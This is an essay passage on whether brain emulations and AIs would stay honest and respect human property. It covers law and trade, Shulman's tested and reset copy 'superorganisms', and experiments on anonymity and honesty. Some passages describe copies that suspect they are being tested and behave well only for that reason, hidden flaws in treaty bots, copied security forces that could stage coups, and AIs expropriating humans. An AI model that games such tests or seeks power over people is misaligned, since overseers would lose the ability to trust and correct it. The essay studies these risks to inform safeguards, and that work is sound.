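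Besides the loss of honest company, two things could change an emulation's values. The first is competition. Salamon cites Nick Bostrom's essay *The Future of Human Evolution* on a world where engineers can produce job skills without the other traits that usually accompany them. An emulation that spent its evenings with friends might lose its livelihood to one that didn't want friends. Bostrom argues that if evolution tends in such directions, we could avoid disaster only through a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-maker at the top. That remedy is uncomfortable for anyone worried about unchecked power.

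Emulations might also edit themselves, and Salamon warns that edited brains could become inhuman fast. Hume asks what a man would choose if he had full power to shape his own disposition. He thinks the man would choose benevolence, since kind feelings are pleasant in themselves and make other people like us. In his view, people fall short because they lack generous feelings, even though they would like to have them. If so, self-editing could make emulations better than the people they came from. But Hume's honest man also wants peace of mind, and an emulation could get that more easily by removing its capacity for guilt.

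Values that never changed would be a problem too. The careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours warns that digital people who neither age nor die could lock in their values for an extended period and, in the worst cases, a stable totalitarian state. A decent man scanned in 1751 might have seen nothing wrong with slavery, and we would not want him in charge today if he still held that view. The optimistic case therefore depends on emulations keeping their consciences while still being able to learn that they were wrong.

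### What would confirm or refute the view

The case for retained conscience implies that, contrary to Glaucon, just and unjust people would still behave differently if they had the ring. Researchers can look for that difference in living people by comparing how the same individuals behave before and after a constraint disappears. Selecting donors by their past conduct could help if those who were kindest to their subordinates are still the kindest once nobody can punish them, even if the average person gets worse. It would not help if nearly everyone ends up behaving equally badly.

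The best evidence would come from long-term studies of people who received power by chance. Gächter and colleagues cite an experiment in which the same people faced a similar pointless rule twice, a month apart. About 61 percent followed it the first time and 62 percent the second, and individuals' tendencies to follow it were also stable. This is mildly encouraging, but a month is very short compared with four thousand years. A direct test would be to leave an emulation unsupervised for three centuries of its own time, which would take less than four months at a speed-up of 1,000. However, the experimenters would presumably still be able to shut the emulation down, and it might guess this and behave well for that reason.

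## The case that law and trade could bind emulations as they bind people

Robin Hanson points out that people already live in peace with millions of strangers whose values they know nothing about, because property, contract and law give them more to gain from peace than from robbery. He therefore cares more that powerful new minds obey a law they share with us than that they share our values. His case for living with emulations doesn't depend on their consciences lasting four thousand years.

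In 2009 Hanson compared this to choosing a country to move to. If you had to leave your own, you would want a place that paid for your skills, sold what you liked cheaply, and protected you from thieves and killers. If you were retiring there, the market for your skills would matter less, but you would still want low prices, agreeable company and protection. You probably wouldn't choose by comparing national answers to a survey of values. You would hardly look for a country full of short, stupid, sickly people either, although most of Hanson's law and economics students wanted robots roughly like that, so that the robots would stay beneath them.

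Hanson thinks we biological people will end up like retirees once artificial minds far surpass us. Our savings could then keep us comfortable at the edge of a very rich world, provided the minds running it applied the same law to us as to one another. But while a retiree can study countries with long records and leave if her choice turns out badly, we would have to judge a society of emulations before it existed and would have nowhere else to go. So although the comparison identifies shared law as the thing to look for, it gives us little reason to expect it.

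Hanson's *Seek Peace, Not Values*, a reply to the philosopher David Chalmers, considers reasons to fear minds with other values. One is an inherited fear of strangers, which made sense when people could keep the peace only with those they knew. Another is that rich newcomers might outbid our descendants for scarce things such as sea views. Shared values make that problem worse, since newcomers who preferred mountains would not compete for the coast. Hanson takes war and theft more seriously, but he argues that the institutions that reduced them rely on people's ability to make commitments and monitor one another's important acts, and rely little on sympathy. The parties need only know what behaviour to expect and be able to translate each other's languages, and emulations of people would manage both from the start.

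### How one law could protect both

An emulation that rents computers from one company, sells designs to another, and saves for when its skills go out of date needs someone to enforce these arrangements. In *Rules*, part of his book *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson argues that weak enforcement in a very competitive economy would let cheats prosper alongside honest workers, so emulations should be especially eager for good courts. Wide surveillance, shallow mind-reading and archived minds might also give those courts better evidence.

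Biological people would hold property under the same law as emulations. They own everything from which an emulation economy would grow, so they could keep land, shares and patents in it. A biological person's shares and an emulation's shares would then be claims on the same company, enforced by the same court. If the court stopped honouring the biological person's shares, the emulation would have to ask how safe its own were. Investors would hold back and lenders would charge more, which would keep harming the emulations that seized the property long after they had taken it.

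The economist Bryan Caplan quotes Hanson's main statement of this argument in a critical post for Econlib (2016). Hanson says we don't kill retirees and take their things partly because doing so would threaten the legal and financial order we all use, and partly because we have social ties to them. He admits that the comparison between retirees and biological humans is imperfect, since workers expect to retire and emulations don't expect to become biological. But emulations would retire too, and would then be vulnerable in similar ways. Hanson calls his conclusion "a reasonable hope".

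### When taking human property would pay

Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, at first found it unlikely that law could protect us from minds far more powerful than we are. Her reconstruction of the argument starts with the case against it. Let V be the value of a person's property to a powerful mind, C the cost of seizing it, and P the value of whatever the person would produce with it. Seizure seems worthwhile whenever V − C is greater than P. Once artificial workers are cheap and skilled, they can put almost any property to better use than its human owner can, so V − C might exceed P soon after they overtake us.

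Grace replies that this calculation covers one powerful mind and one person, while a society contains many of each. Without law, the strongest coalition takes what it likes until a stronger one forms, and the constant conflict harms everyone. Law works as a promise by a very large group to side with whoever is being dominated in any smaller fight. A mind that robs a weak person then faces opposition from everyone else, which makes C enormous.

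The majority could still agree to rob the weak. Grace gives two reasons why that would be hard, neither of which depends on human nature. First, plotters have to recruit a majority before anyone reports them, and each new recruit makes discovery more likely. Second, if they succeeded, the winners would belong to a smaller group that had just shown it was willing to loot a minority, and many of them could expect to be in the next minority.

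The strength of that second reason depends on how much there is to steal. Suppose emulations divide all human property in proportion to what each already owns, and that anyone robbed later loses everything. If humans own 5 percent of all wealth, an emulation with 95 units ends up with 100, so it loses on average if its chance of being robbed later rises by more than 5 percentage points. If humans own half, the emulation doubles its wealth, and the break-even increase is 50 points. On these assumptions, the break-even increase always equals the human share. This calculation leaves out the costs of fighting and the damage to the economy, which both favour restraint. It still suggests that human retirees would be safer owning a small share of a huge economy than most of it. In Hanson's scenario, humans start out owning nearly everything, though emulations would also be at their weakest then.

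Grace also lists compassion and conformity as supports for law that may be unique to humans. She worries that an AI might have neither. A faithful emulation would have both, so her argument is stronger for emulations than for the AIs she had in mind.

### Laws that protect only insiders

Emulations have less reason to fear being robbed next if they can all see where the robbery will stop. If Anyone Builds It's *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, an online companion to a book on the dangers of superhuman AI, gives the example of a man who takes eggs from a hen in his barn. Nobody who sees him decides he is a thief and refuses to trade with him. AIs could likewise respect one another's property and ignore ours. Emulations could do the same if their courts cancelled every biological person's claims and upheld everyone else's. Hart's slave-owners lived under such laws and treated one another scrupulously.

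Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, replies that we don't trade with ants mainly because we can't communicate with them, whereas AIs can communicate with us. He notes that Amazon is far better at large-scale coordination than a man selling ice cream on a beach, but the man's property is safe from Amazon because both are under the same legal system. He thinks conquerors who took nearly everything usually took it from people outside their own legal system.

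The removal of the Cherokees is a harder case for this reply, because they could negotiate and had treaties with the United States. Assadi, an advocate of shared property rights, tells the story briefly to show that the removal was costly to Americans. Thomas Jefferson's policy had been to persuade Indian tribes to give up hunting and older ways of farming for more efficient agriculture. They would then need far less land, and Jefferson thought the government could easily take most of the rest without harming them. Assadi says the policy worked well for many tribes, including the Cherokees, but Andrew Jackson's administration still took their lands and sent them to Oklahoma. Assadi blames racist ideology and says the government had too few police to keep white settlers out.

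The Cherokees had therefore made agreements and adapted to their neighbours' economy, much as Hanson would advise a weaker party to do, but they lacked a power that would restrain its own citizens for their benefit. According to Assadi, the removal made it much harder for other tribes to take American offers seriously, and it worsened the costly Indian Wars. Breaking faith did carry a penalty, but the alarm Assadi describes spread among other tribes, who had good reason to think they might be next. White landowners had no reason to share that fear, because everyone could see that the division was between Indians and whites. The settlers got land, while the whole country shared the cost of the later wars.

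The Cherokee case shows that treaties and trade protect a group poorly when the stronger side can single it out without making its own members nervous. Jefferson's gentler policy is not very reassuring either, because he too expected the Cherokees to give up most of their land. But the case doesn't show that a shared legal order fails whenever one side is weaker, since Assadi can fairly say that the Cherokees never fully belonged to one.

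Grace anticipated this problem and argues that a clean division is dangerous. Each member of the stronger side expects the others to join in robbing the weaker side, and robbing one well-marked group looks like an exception that won't be repeated. She prefers a wide range of minds, including mixtures of human and machine, with trade and friendships across the boundaries. Hanson similarly recommends that emulations and humans live intermingled and use the same institutions.

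Emulations would start with an advantage, because some people would have interests on both sides. An emulation might have a biological daughter, and a biological investor might plan to be scanned. A large difference in speed would weaken these ties. At 1,000 times human speed, thirty years of an emulation's life would pass in eleven days, and few friendships would survive if the emulation had to wait what felt like a couple of hours for its biological friend to finish a sentence.

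Humans might also be the first to separate themselves legally from emulations. In another Econlib post, Caplan predicts that most people, and therefore their legal systems, would not regard emulations as human, and that a large majority of emulations would effectively be slaves. An enslaved emulation with no property would have no claims to lose if the legal order collapsed. In an Econlib exchange with Caplan the month before, Hanson said he had never claimed that emulations would not be slaves. He claimed only that we lack good reason to expect most of them to be slaves, since most people in history were not, even when competition was fierce.

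AIs are in a similar position, and Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that under present law they are probably in a prisoner's dilemma with humans, where each side does better by disabling the other, whatever the other does, although both would prefer peace. Salib and Goldstein's remedy is to give AIs basic private-law rights, such as the right to hold property and make contracts. Assadi notes that they assume AIs would still want to buy human labour. His own version drops that assumption, which brings it closer to Hanson's argument about retirees.

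### Changing the law instead of breaking it

A majority strong enough to break the law is usually strong enough to change it. Assadi's example is Alaska, whose property he values at about a trillion dollars. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution, strip Alaskans of their rights and divide the proceeds, and they would win any war that followed. He thinks the main reason they don't is that nobody would feel that their property was safe afterwards. Interviewing him in *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, the podcast host Filan (2026) said that Alaskans are also protected by being in much the same position as other Americans. Biological people who produce nothing would not have that similarity to fast emulations.

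*Won't AIs need the rule of law?* imagines a city whose laws give mice most of the property and every important decision. No one would expect the mice to stay in charge for long, even if no one could say when the revolution would come. The example fits a world where humans try to rule emulations better than it fits Hanson's, where humans only want to keep their investments. Even in Hanson's world, though, emulations who controlled the legislature could impoverish humans without openly seizing their property. For example, they might tax idle land and savings at rates that working emulations could pay and retired humans could not. Such a tax would look like ordinary policy, so it might not alarm anyone else.

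Humans would be best protected against such a tax if others had to pay it too. If retired emulations, charities and pension funds also lived on savings, humans would have allies with votes and money. Hanson expects lineages to be even better than today's families at forming coalitions, and says emulation law may need stronger safeguards to keep them from influencing legal decisions.

### Owners who produce nothing

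*Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) doubts that humans would keep living comfortably off their capital in a competitive AI economy, even if they owned everything at the start. Russian landowners and industrialists had legal title to their property, and they lost it after 1917. Assadi uses the same episode to defend property. He says that after the Bolsheviks confiscated nearly all land and factories, industrial output fell by 80 percent and the grain harvest by 40 percent, though a world war and a civil war account for some of that. Lenin retreated from the policy within a few years, but he didn't give the old owners their estates back. Emulations could likewise discover that expropriation was a mistake too late to help the humans they had robbed.

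Filan objects to Assadi that a society could protect everyone who still produces something and exclude everyone who doesn't, without discouraging any productive work. Assadi replies that today's productive AIs will eventually become obsolete while still owning their savings, so they won't want a rule that lets others liquidate the useless. Even a group that felt safe might hesitate to adopt such a rule, because the workers it hires could strike or demand higher pay once they saw what happened to the idle.

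This reply suits emulations well, because the skills of a lineage scanned from one generation's best engineer could later become worthless. But emulations that could retrain indefinitely, or that never expected to stop working, would have less to fear. Filan also points out that the victors could run more copies of themselves on the victims' computers, a benefit the other states would not get from conquering Alaska.

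### What has to hold

The argument depends above all on no single group being able to win outright. A mind stronger than everyone else combined needs no allies and has no reason to care what others conclude about it when it robs someone. A large population doesn't guarantee a balance of power. A billion emulations from three close-knit lineages may find it almost as easy to conspire as three people would, and a united superorganism could count as one party. Assadi accepts that his argument fails if one AI quickly surpasses everyone else, and guesses that expropriation is more likely when a powerful and sharply separate society of AIs suddenly meets ours.

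Human property claims also have to be hard to separate from those of emulations. Humans and emulations would need to hold the same kinds of shares under the same rules before emulations became powerful, because emulations would have much less reason to agree to this arrangement afterwards. Separate courts or special categories of human property would make human claims easier to exclude, even if they were meant to protect humans.

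The peace would have to last a long time as emulations experience it. Caplan calculates that if each generation of emulations had a 0.5 percent chance of expropriating humanity, the risk would be around 40 percent in each human year, which implies about a hundred generations a year. If a generation lasted thirty subjective years and emulations ran 1,000 times as fast as people, the yearly risk would be about 15 percent. At five times human speed, it would be less than 0.1 percent. Caplan doesn't expect such a revolt, because he thinks people would select emulations for docility.

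Hanson replied that he had offered a hope but no guarantee, and that he could say little about what would follow the year or two he expects the age of emulations to last. Caplan asked again whether his own arithmetic was wrong. Caplan's arithmetic is weak because it assumes that every generation brings the same new risk. If a balance among many lineages keeps the peace, the danger comes when one lineage pulls ahead or when a clear division forms between humans and everyone else. A faster society would still reach such moments sooner, and biological people would have less time to notice them.

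## The case that saved and tested copies could replace social constraints

In Caplan's arithmetic, every new generation of emulations has another chance to turn on humanity. Shulman suggests a way to keep the generations the same. An owner could find one emulation that behaves well, save it, and keep filling every post with new copies of that saved state. Nobody would then have to rely on a conscience lasting four thousand years or on fast minds respecting the courts.

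Suppose a government wants honest customs inspectors. It scans a candidate, saves the emulation, and runs a thousand copies in a thousand staged situations. One copy is offered a bribe, and another is ordered to let a minister's cargo through without inspection. Testers can also observe the software directly while a copy decides. If the copies do well, the government fills its posts with new copies started from the original saved state. After a short period of work, a fresh copy replaces each inspector, before experience has changed the inspector's values.

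The members of Shulman's superorganism would consent to this replacement because they share the group's aims. Each could count on the others to want the same thing, so they could act together even without laws to bind them.

### What the tests could show

Yudkowsky thinks some dispositions stay inactive until a person has power, and a staged situation might expose them. Testers could convince a copy that it had just won control of the country and then watch what it did. A copy restarted from the saved state wouldn't remember earlier trials, so it couldn't learn from them how to pass.

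The copy might still suspect that it was being tested, because it would know that governments test emulations this way. Its good behaviour would then be weak evidence of loyalty. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) points out that an owner might encourage this suspicion as a safeguard once an emulation is at work. But an emulation that behaves well because somebody may be watching is under an ordinary social constraint.

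Even convincing tests leave a margin of error. If 1,000 copies each refuse a bribe, in situations that fairly represent the job, testers can be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 3 in 1,000 such offers would succeed. If a million inspectors each received one offer, up to 3,000 might accept. Testing would also be expensive at first. Running an early emulation at human speed is estimated to cost $40,000 an hour, so a thousand week-long trials would cost about $6.7 billion.

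Replacing copies does more for safety than testing them if the main danger is slow moral decline. Suppose again that the risk of decline is 0.1 percent a year, which adds up to about 5 percent over a fifty-year career. If fresh copies replaced a million inspectors every week, about 19 inspectors would decline in any given week, and all of them would be replaced by the end of it.

But replacement removes only what experience has added, including any memory of being fooled. A smuggler who finds an argument that works on one inspector can use it word for word on the inspector's replacement the next week. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) warn that someone with an exact copy of a mind could experiment on it until he had perfected an attack, then use it on all related minds.

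### Why such groups might spread

Shulman expects competition to favour emulations that accept deletion. People's output varies greatly with tiredness, distraction and boredom. An employer could save an emulation when it is working at its best, start a copy for each short job, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour.

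Training could bring larger gains. A company could train a million copies in different ways, use the best performers as the template for the next generation, and delete the rest. It could also alter the software to mimic drugs or brain surgery, although most of the altered copies would probably be impaired or mentally ill. Emulations that cared about their own survival would try to escape such treatment. But in a market where wages barely cover computer rental, a lineage that accepted it could outbid the others for computing time.

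Trade secrets also give superorganisms an advantage. If a company spends heavily to train an excellent engineer, and the engineer's copies are free to copy themselves, they will flood the market and the company will never recover its money. Patents and copyright might help, but stolen workers would be worth far more than stolen software, so piracy would be tempting. Members of a superorganism would limit their own numbers without legal enforcement, because they share the aims that the profits fund.

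The last advantage is that a superorganism would be more willing to accept losses. Shulman imagines two powers with weapons of mass destruction, one a superorganism and the other a population of individuals who care about themselves. Whichever strikes first destroys the other completely, but retaliation kills 90 percent of the attacker's population. If the individuals struck first, each would face a 90 percent chance of death, which they would regard as a disaster. The superorganism already deletes and replaces its members every day, and it could restart the lost ones on new computers built with the spoils of war.

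The example works only if the saved states and enough industry survive the retaliation. Being ready to accept losses also isn't a motive for war, and an owner could test for peaceful aims as well as loyalty. Still, a neighbour that relied on the threat of retaliation would have lost much of its protection.

Copies could accept deletion without holding unusual beliefs. Some people who think about duplication conclude that deleting a copy made the night before is no worse than forgetting a drunken evening. Others might regard deletion as death but accept it for a cause. Shulman suggests that a soldier who would die for her country once might do so a hundred million times if other copies could take up her projects.

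### Hanson's reply

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Robin Hanson answers that shared values have rarely held large groups together. Values are more closely shared within one organism than within a species, and within a team or firm than within a nation. He finds this unsurprising because the parts of a large system adapt to different local conditions, which may make their values diverge. Finding and removing the differences could take considerable resources, and even parties with identical values can coordinate badly.

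Hanson also thinks that replacing everyone with copies of a single version would slow innovation. Copies that spend years on different tasks learn different things, and there may be no easy way to merge that knowledge into one mind. The copy with the best average performance may be much worse at each job than the specialist in that job. Genetic and cultural evolution have long shaped people to work in loyal teams, so he suspects that making them even more loyal would weaken something else, such as mental agility.

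In his view, property, contract and trade would secure most of the gains anyway. Farmers have long lived knowing that they would starve if their land yielded too little, without first having to be made selfless. An emulation could agree before its creation that it would start with certain resources and that its life would end when it could no longer pay for them. Emulations would need property rights in any case to stop other lineages from robbing or enslaving them. Applying the same rights among the copies of one person would then take little extra effort.

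The dispute depends partly on how much a worker has to learn on the job. A customs inspector might manage with a week of memory and good notes, but a detective who needs six months to understand a fraud could not. Shulman allows for such work by having the owner save a new state once the worker has acquired the knowledge. Those six months may also have changed the detective's loyalties, so the owner would have to test the new state too. Frequent replacement keeps values stable but discards what workers have learned, and Hanson is right that this would be a serious loss in a changing economy.

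One reader of Hanson's post suggested that members of a superorganism need to put the group's orders above their own lives but could differ in everything else. Specialists could then keep what they had learned as long as that one loyalty survived. Armies and religious orders already instill some of this loyalty in ordinary people, though desertion and schism show how far short they fall.

Hanson makes a good case that superorganisms would not naturally keep growing until one of them ran the world. His historical pattern is weaker evidence about copies than about families and nations, since no nation could copy its most loyal citizens. But the reasons he gives for the pattern would also apply to copies that did different work in different places.

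Hanson's reply is less reassuring about safety, because a group could be dangerous without spanning the world. He concedes that all the workers who do some range of tasks may be copies of one intensely trained emulation, and that they would find it easier to coordinate on values. A police force or an army could be made up of such copies. Its members could also act together where contracts can't be enforced, as in a coup. Shulman has therefore shown how a determined group could hold together without law, even if most of the economy would probably not work this way, for the reasons Hanson gives.

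### Police, tyrants and treaties

A government staffed by copies could watch its population very closely. Shulman imagines one such copy for every other resident. These copies could suppress weapons of mass destruction, control experiments on emulations, and uphold a liberal democratic constitution. They could equally maintain a permanent tyranny for a ruler who no longer needed anyone's willing help.

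Testing officers for loyalty to a constitution would be much harder than testing whether they obey a dictator, because constitutions change and officials disagree about what they mean. A force that resisted every change might block a lawful amendment. If the testers selected for obedience to the proper authorities instead, the force might carry out a coup if the orders were formally correct.

The same methods might ease the distrust that Hobbes described, even between lineages that could not safely admit each other's spies. Shulman proposes monitoring teams with members from both sides. They would work inside an open-source program that protected them from tampering, and all members could inspect the same sensory feeds. Each member would have an independent way to alert the outside world. Messages would be public, and short enough to leave little room for codes. The team would regularly return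 to saved states and forget what it had seen, so a country could admit inspectors without revealing its defences.

Either side might have hidden something in the inspectors. Bostrom and Shulman discuss this danger for "treaty bots", artificial minds that enforce an agreement. If two parties build one together, the less skilled party may miss a flaw the other has hidden in it. The less skilled party could design the bot alone and let the other inspect it, but may not be able to make it good enough. A government could more easily build its own enforcers, because it trusts its own engineers. Rulers may therefore be able to use copied enforcers on their subjects before rival states can use them to keep the peace.

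Shulman thinks superorganisms would raise the risk that a single power with bad values takes over. He thinks they would also lower the risk that unrestrained competition strips emulations of everything humans value, because they could agree to limit that competition. He advises shaping the first emulations through careful selection, testing and cultivation.

### Secure hardware

Testing a saved state is no use if an intruder can change it afterward. One alteration would subvert every later copy, and the copies might not notice anything wrong. An intruder could also steal computing time and run an army on other people's machines. Bostrom and Shulman add that a conqueror who replaces a digital population keeps the hardware working, whereas killing a human population destroys a country's production. This makes digital populations especially attractive to attack.

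In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) conclude that the danger of emulation is closely tied to whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security. Emulation looks comparatively safe if owners can enforce their property rights in computing time, but it is more likely to destabilise relations between states if thieves can easily take that time. They tentatively lean toward publishing the technology openly, which makes emulation safer if computers are secure but may make matters worse if insecurity is deep and unavoidable.

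Recent evidence leaves the question open. Schneier (2026) writes in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?* that current AI models are getting very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Attackers will use them to break into systems of all kinds, and defenders will use them to find and patch the same flaws. Mozilla, for example, used Anthropic's Mythos model to find 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser. This is encouraging for defenders, but it also shows that flaws can remain in code that programmers have been able to inspect for two decades. A superorganism would be unusually exposed because a single flaw might give an intruder access to every member.

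### Who holds the saved states

Somebody also has to choose the saved state, design the tests and decide when to replace the copies. If a force is made up of a million interchangeable officers, whoever makes these decisions controls all of them. The human-safety premise then has to hold for that person, who would have more power than almost any ruler in history.

Dividing the job among several institutions would keep any one of them from replacing the force alone. For example, a legislature could store the saved state, a court could approve the tests, and a separate agency could run the machines. Bostrom and Shulman similarly want several parts of society to jointly supervise and control any autonomous security force, with active measures against coups. They also suggest that an earlier saved version of a mind could observe the effects of later changes and veto those it disliked.

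The officials who shared control would stay honest because rivals would watch them and courts could jail them. Saved copies would then extend the reach of social constraints without replacing them. They would fully replace those constraints only if the superorganism controlled its own saved states, and everyone else's safety would then depend on earlier tests whose results nobody could act on any longer.

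### The moral cost of control

This kind of control requires owners to deceive, reset and delete minds that may be as conscious as we are. Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, proposes judging the treatment of emulated animals by analogy with real ones, so if it is wrong to pinch a real mouse's tail, it is wrong to pinch an emulated one's. He told Live Science, in *Uploading the Mind*, that an emulated human's suffering is as bad as a real human's, and that we should treat emulations well even if we doubt that they feel anything.

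Deletion is harder to judge than suffering. Sandberg describes the loss of an emulation with a backup as a partial death, which seems less bad than an ordinary death. But according to *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), some supporters of emulation believe that any branch immediately becomes a distinct person, who dies if the branch is ended. If they are right, replacing a force of a million officers every week would kill 52 million people a year. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues in *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI* that whether a restored mind is the same person can be a matter of degree. On that view, short runs would be easier to defend than long ones.

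Bradley and Saad illustrate the wider objection with an imaginary emulation called Emma. Her makers trick her into thinking she has escaped, then watch whether she tries to copy herself or exterminate her enemies. When she chooses badly, they erase her memory and adjust her mind. They put her through bereavement and betrayal to test whether she stays loyal. For office work, they repeatedly reset her to a state in which she believes she has just come back from a nice vacation. Bradley and Saad count ten wrongs in her treatment, including deception, brainwashing, confinement and destruction.

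They also reject some obvious remedies. Backups might reduce wrongful destruction but would multiply wrongful creation. Giving Emma a lot of pleasure wouldn't cancel what her makers did to her, and pleasure for one copy can't make up for the suffering of another, just as a thief can't repay his victim with a gift to a stranger. If Emma's makers and every other company justify themselves by saying that a less scrupulous competitor would otherwise get there first, they create the race that each of them fears.

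Unlike Shulman's volunteers, Emma had no earlier self who could agree to the process, because her makers built her from an average of thousands of brain scans. Before her scan, a volunteer could agree to deception and deletion. But people in medical trials can normally withdraw, and a copy can't withdraw from a test it doesn't know about. It is also unclear whether a volunteer can consent for copies who may be different people. Sandberg leaves open whether an emulation may volunteer for painful or lethal experiments. Current rules on self-experimentation forbid it, though ideas of acceptable risk have changed before.

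Members' willingness would weaken the objection but not remove it. Bostrom and Shulman warn that an unusually compliant person could copy herself into an enormous exploited underclass if employers wanted such workers. They also worry about engineered consent. That danger is greatest in a superorganism, because the owner has a strong reason to select and train members for the attitudes that make them agree to deletion.

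Owners could store copies instead of deleting them. Bostrom and Shulman suggest something similar for early AIs, which could be saved and compensated later, once it was safe to run them freely. Bradley and Saad ask what would ensure that nobody eventually destroyed such backups. Even a well-meaning owner might go bankrupt or sell the machines before keeping a promise to a stored copy. *Sims and Vulnerability* (2022) argues that the vulnerability of emulations is more a matter of institutional design than of individual ethics. A promise to a stored mind would need an institution that outlasted the person who made it.

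## How people behave when no one can identify them

In *Giving in Dictator Games*, Koch and Normann (2006) gave students nearly the anonymity of Glaucon's ring. Each of 36 students in London received an envelope holding ten £1 coins and ten metal discs of the same size and weight. In a private cubicle, each student put ten of the twenty pieces into a padded envelope for a stranger and kept the rest. A few other students had received only discs, so an envelope without coins could have come from someone who had no money to give. The experimenters posted the coins, without explanation, to people they had picked at random from phone books. The recipients did not know that anyone had decided how much to send them.

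Of the 36 students, 23 kept all their money. The other 13 gave away about a quarter of theirs on average, and three of them sent £4 or £5. Contrary to Glaucon's prediction, the students did not all act alike. If people were decent only when somebody might find out, all 36 should have kept everything.

In a second version, the strangers also received the instructions, so they could tell whether someone had treated them well or badly. Fifteen of 36 students gave something, and the average gift rose only from 9.4 to 10.3 percent of the money. Koch and Normann conclude that the givers acted from inner motives, such as concern for others, guilt, or a wish to think well of themselves. Groups of 36 are too small to rule out a moderate effect from informing the strangers, but a large one looks unlikely.

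### Generosity without an audience

In a dictator game, one player divides some money and the other has to accept the result. Usually the players don't know each other's names, but the experimenter can see who gave what. Koch and Normann cite an experiment of this kind in which 70 percent of dictators gave something and the average gift was 24 percent of the money.

Hoffman, McCabe and colleagues (1991), in *Preferences, Property Rights and Anonymity in Bargaining Games*, suspected that such dictators were trying not to look greedy to the experimenter, or hoped to be invited to later experiments. They devised the double-blind procedure that Koch and Normann borrowed, in which only the dictator can know what he gave. Their version used dollar bills and blank slips of paper, and each dictator opened his envelope inside a large cardboard box. About two-thirds of the 36 dictators gave nothing,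 and 84 percent gave at most one dollar out of ten. Two split the money evenly, and one gave away nine dollars. The average gift was about 9 percent of the money.

Anonymity from the experimenter therefore seems to reduce people's generosity by more than half. The comparison isn't perfect, because different teams ran the two experiments. Koch and Normann also mention a later study by Bolton, Katok and Zwick in which this anonymity made no significant difference.

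Hoffman and colleagues got nearly the same result even when the experimenter could see what each dictator gave. In this version, dictators won their role by scoring well on a current-affairs quiz. The instructions said they had earned it, and described the division as a sale in which they named the price. They gave so little that the difference from the double-blind group was not statistically significant. A lineage that had outcompeted everyone else would surely believe it had earned its position, and on this evidence it might be stingy even when everyone could see what it did.

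In 2011 the legal scholar Christoph Engel pooled the results of more than a hundred papers on dictator games. On average, dictators gave away about 28 percent of the money, and a little over a third gave nothing. FORRT's *Dictator games*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records that Zhang and Ortmann (2014) re-analysed Engel's data and found his conclusions robust with one exception. Engel had reported that letting dictators take money from the other player, as well as give it, made no significant difference. Zhang and Ortmann found that dictators give much less when they have the option to take, perhaps because giving nothing then already feels like restraint. Any emulation with power over other people's property would have that option, so the ordinary game probably overstates how generous people would be in its position.

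### Painted eyes

Some psychologists thought people were so sensitive to being watched that even a picture of eyes would make them behave better. Haley and Fessler reported in 2005 that stylised eyes made players in the dictator game more generous. If this finding had held up, it would have supported the view that decency depends on constraints, because it would have meant that people behave well partly out of a reflex that a drawing can trigger.

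The claim that artificial signs of being watched, such as pictures of eyes, make people more generous has not held up. Northover, Pedersen and colleagues, in *Artificial surveillance cues do not increase generosity*, combined the existing experiments in two meta-analyses and found no evidence for the effect. One covered 26 experiments with 2,700 participants, according to The Psychologist. Northover thinks the results warrant scepticism about the effect, but does not call them the final word.

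Researchers still dispute whether images of eyes change behaviour outside the laboratory. Nettle (2022), in *Breaking cover on the watching eyes effect*, concedes that the effect is fragile in economic games, but objects that the generosity meta-analysis left out field studies like his own. A separate meta-analysis, *Do ‘watching eyes’ influence antisocial behavior?*, pooled 15 experiments with 2,035 people and found that images of eyes reduced antisocial behaviour by 35 percent. Such images may therefore deter some bicycle thieves even if they don't make people more generous. Neither result is strong evidence about the effect of real observers. Hoffman's dictators were responding to a person who could see what they did, and an emulation whose owner logs its every action is always in that position.

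### Lying about a die

Economists study cheating, as distinct from keeping money that an experimenter handed over, by asking people to roll a die in private and report the number. They pay more for higher numbers. No one can tell whether a particular person lied, but the experimenters know what a large group of honest people would report.

In a common test of honesty, people roll a die in private and are paid according to the number they report. If the payment in dollars equals that number, honest people would earn $3.50 on average, and people who always reported a six would earn $6. In 2019 Johannes Abeler, Daniele Nosenzo and Collin Raymond published a meta-analysis of 90 studies of this kind, with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries. On average, participants gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying, which in this example would mean earning a little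 over $4.10.

That average could arise because a quarter of people always claim a six while the rest tell the truth, or because nearly everyone exaggerates slightly. A selection board would find the first case much easier, because it could try to screen out the liars. In the second case, almost any candidate would cheat a little, and so would all her copies, but few would cheat outrageously. The data show some of each. In many experiments, people report both the best and second-best numbers too often, which makes sense only if some liars care about looking honest.

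Abeler and his co-authors compared many possible explanations with the data. The ones the data did not rule out combined a wish to be honest with a wish to be seen as honest. Supporters of emulation can rely on the first wish, because it needs no audience. The second is a concern for reputation that persists even when nobody can prove a lie, and it is harder to predict what would happen to it in an emulation whose only company was its own copies.

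Pooled studies differ on whether people lie more when they can gain more money. Abeler and his co-authors found that the size of the reward, which ranged from a few cents to $50, made little difference. *The truth about lies*, a meta-analysis of 565 experiments that also included coin flips and other tasks, found that dishonesty did depend on how much people could gain, as well as on their age and gender. It also found more dishonesty in laboratories than in field studies. This is mildly encouraging, since the money in a laboratory comes from a research budget, and people may take lying for it less seriously than a lie that hurts someone they could meet.

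### Seventeen thousand wallets

*Civic honesty around the globe* (Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues, 2019) reports the largest field experiment on honesty. Research assistants walked into banks, hotels, post offices, theatres and police stations in 355 cities in 40 countries. Each time, an assistant told an employee at the counter that he had found a wallet around the corner, asked the employee to take care of it, and hurried out without leaving his name. The wallets were transparent cases containing a key, a shopping list and the owner's business cards. Some held no money, and others held the local equivalent of $13.45. The researchers then waited to see which employees would email the owner.

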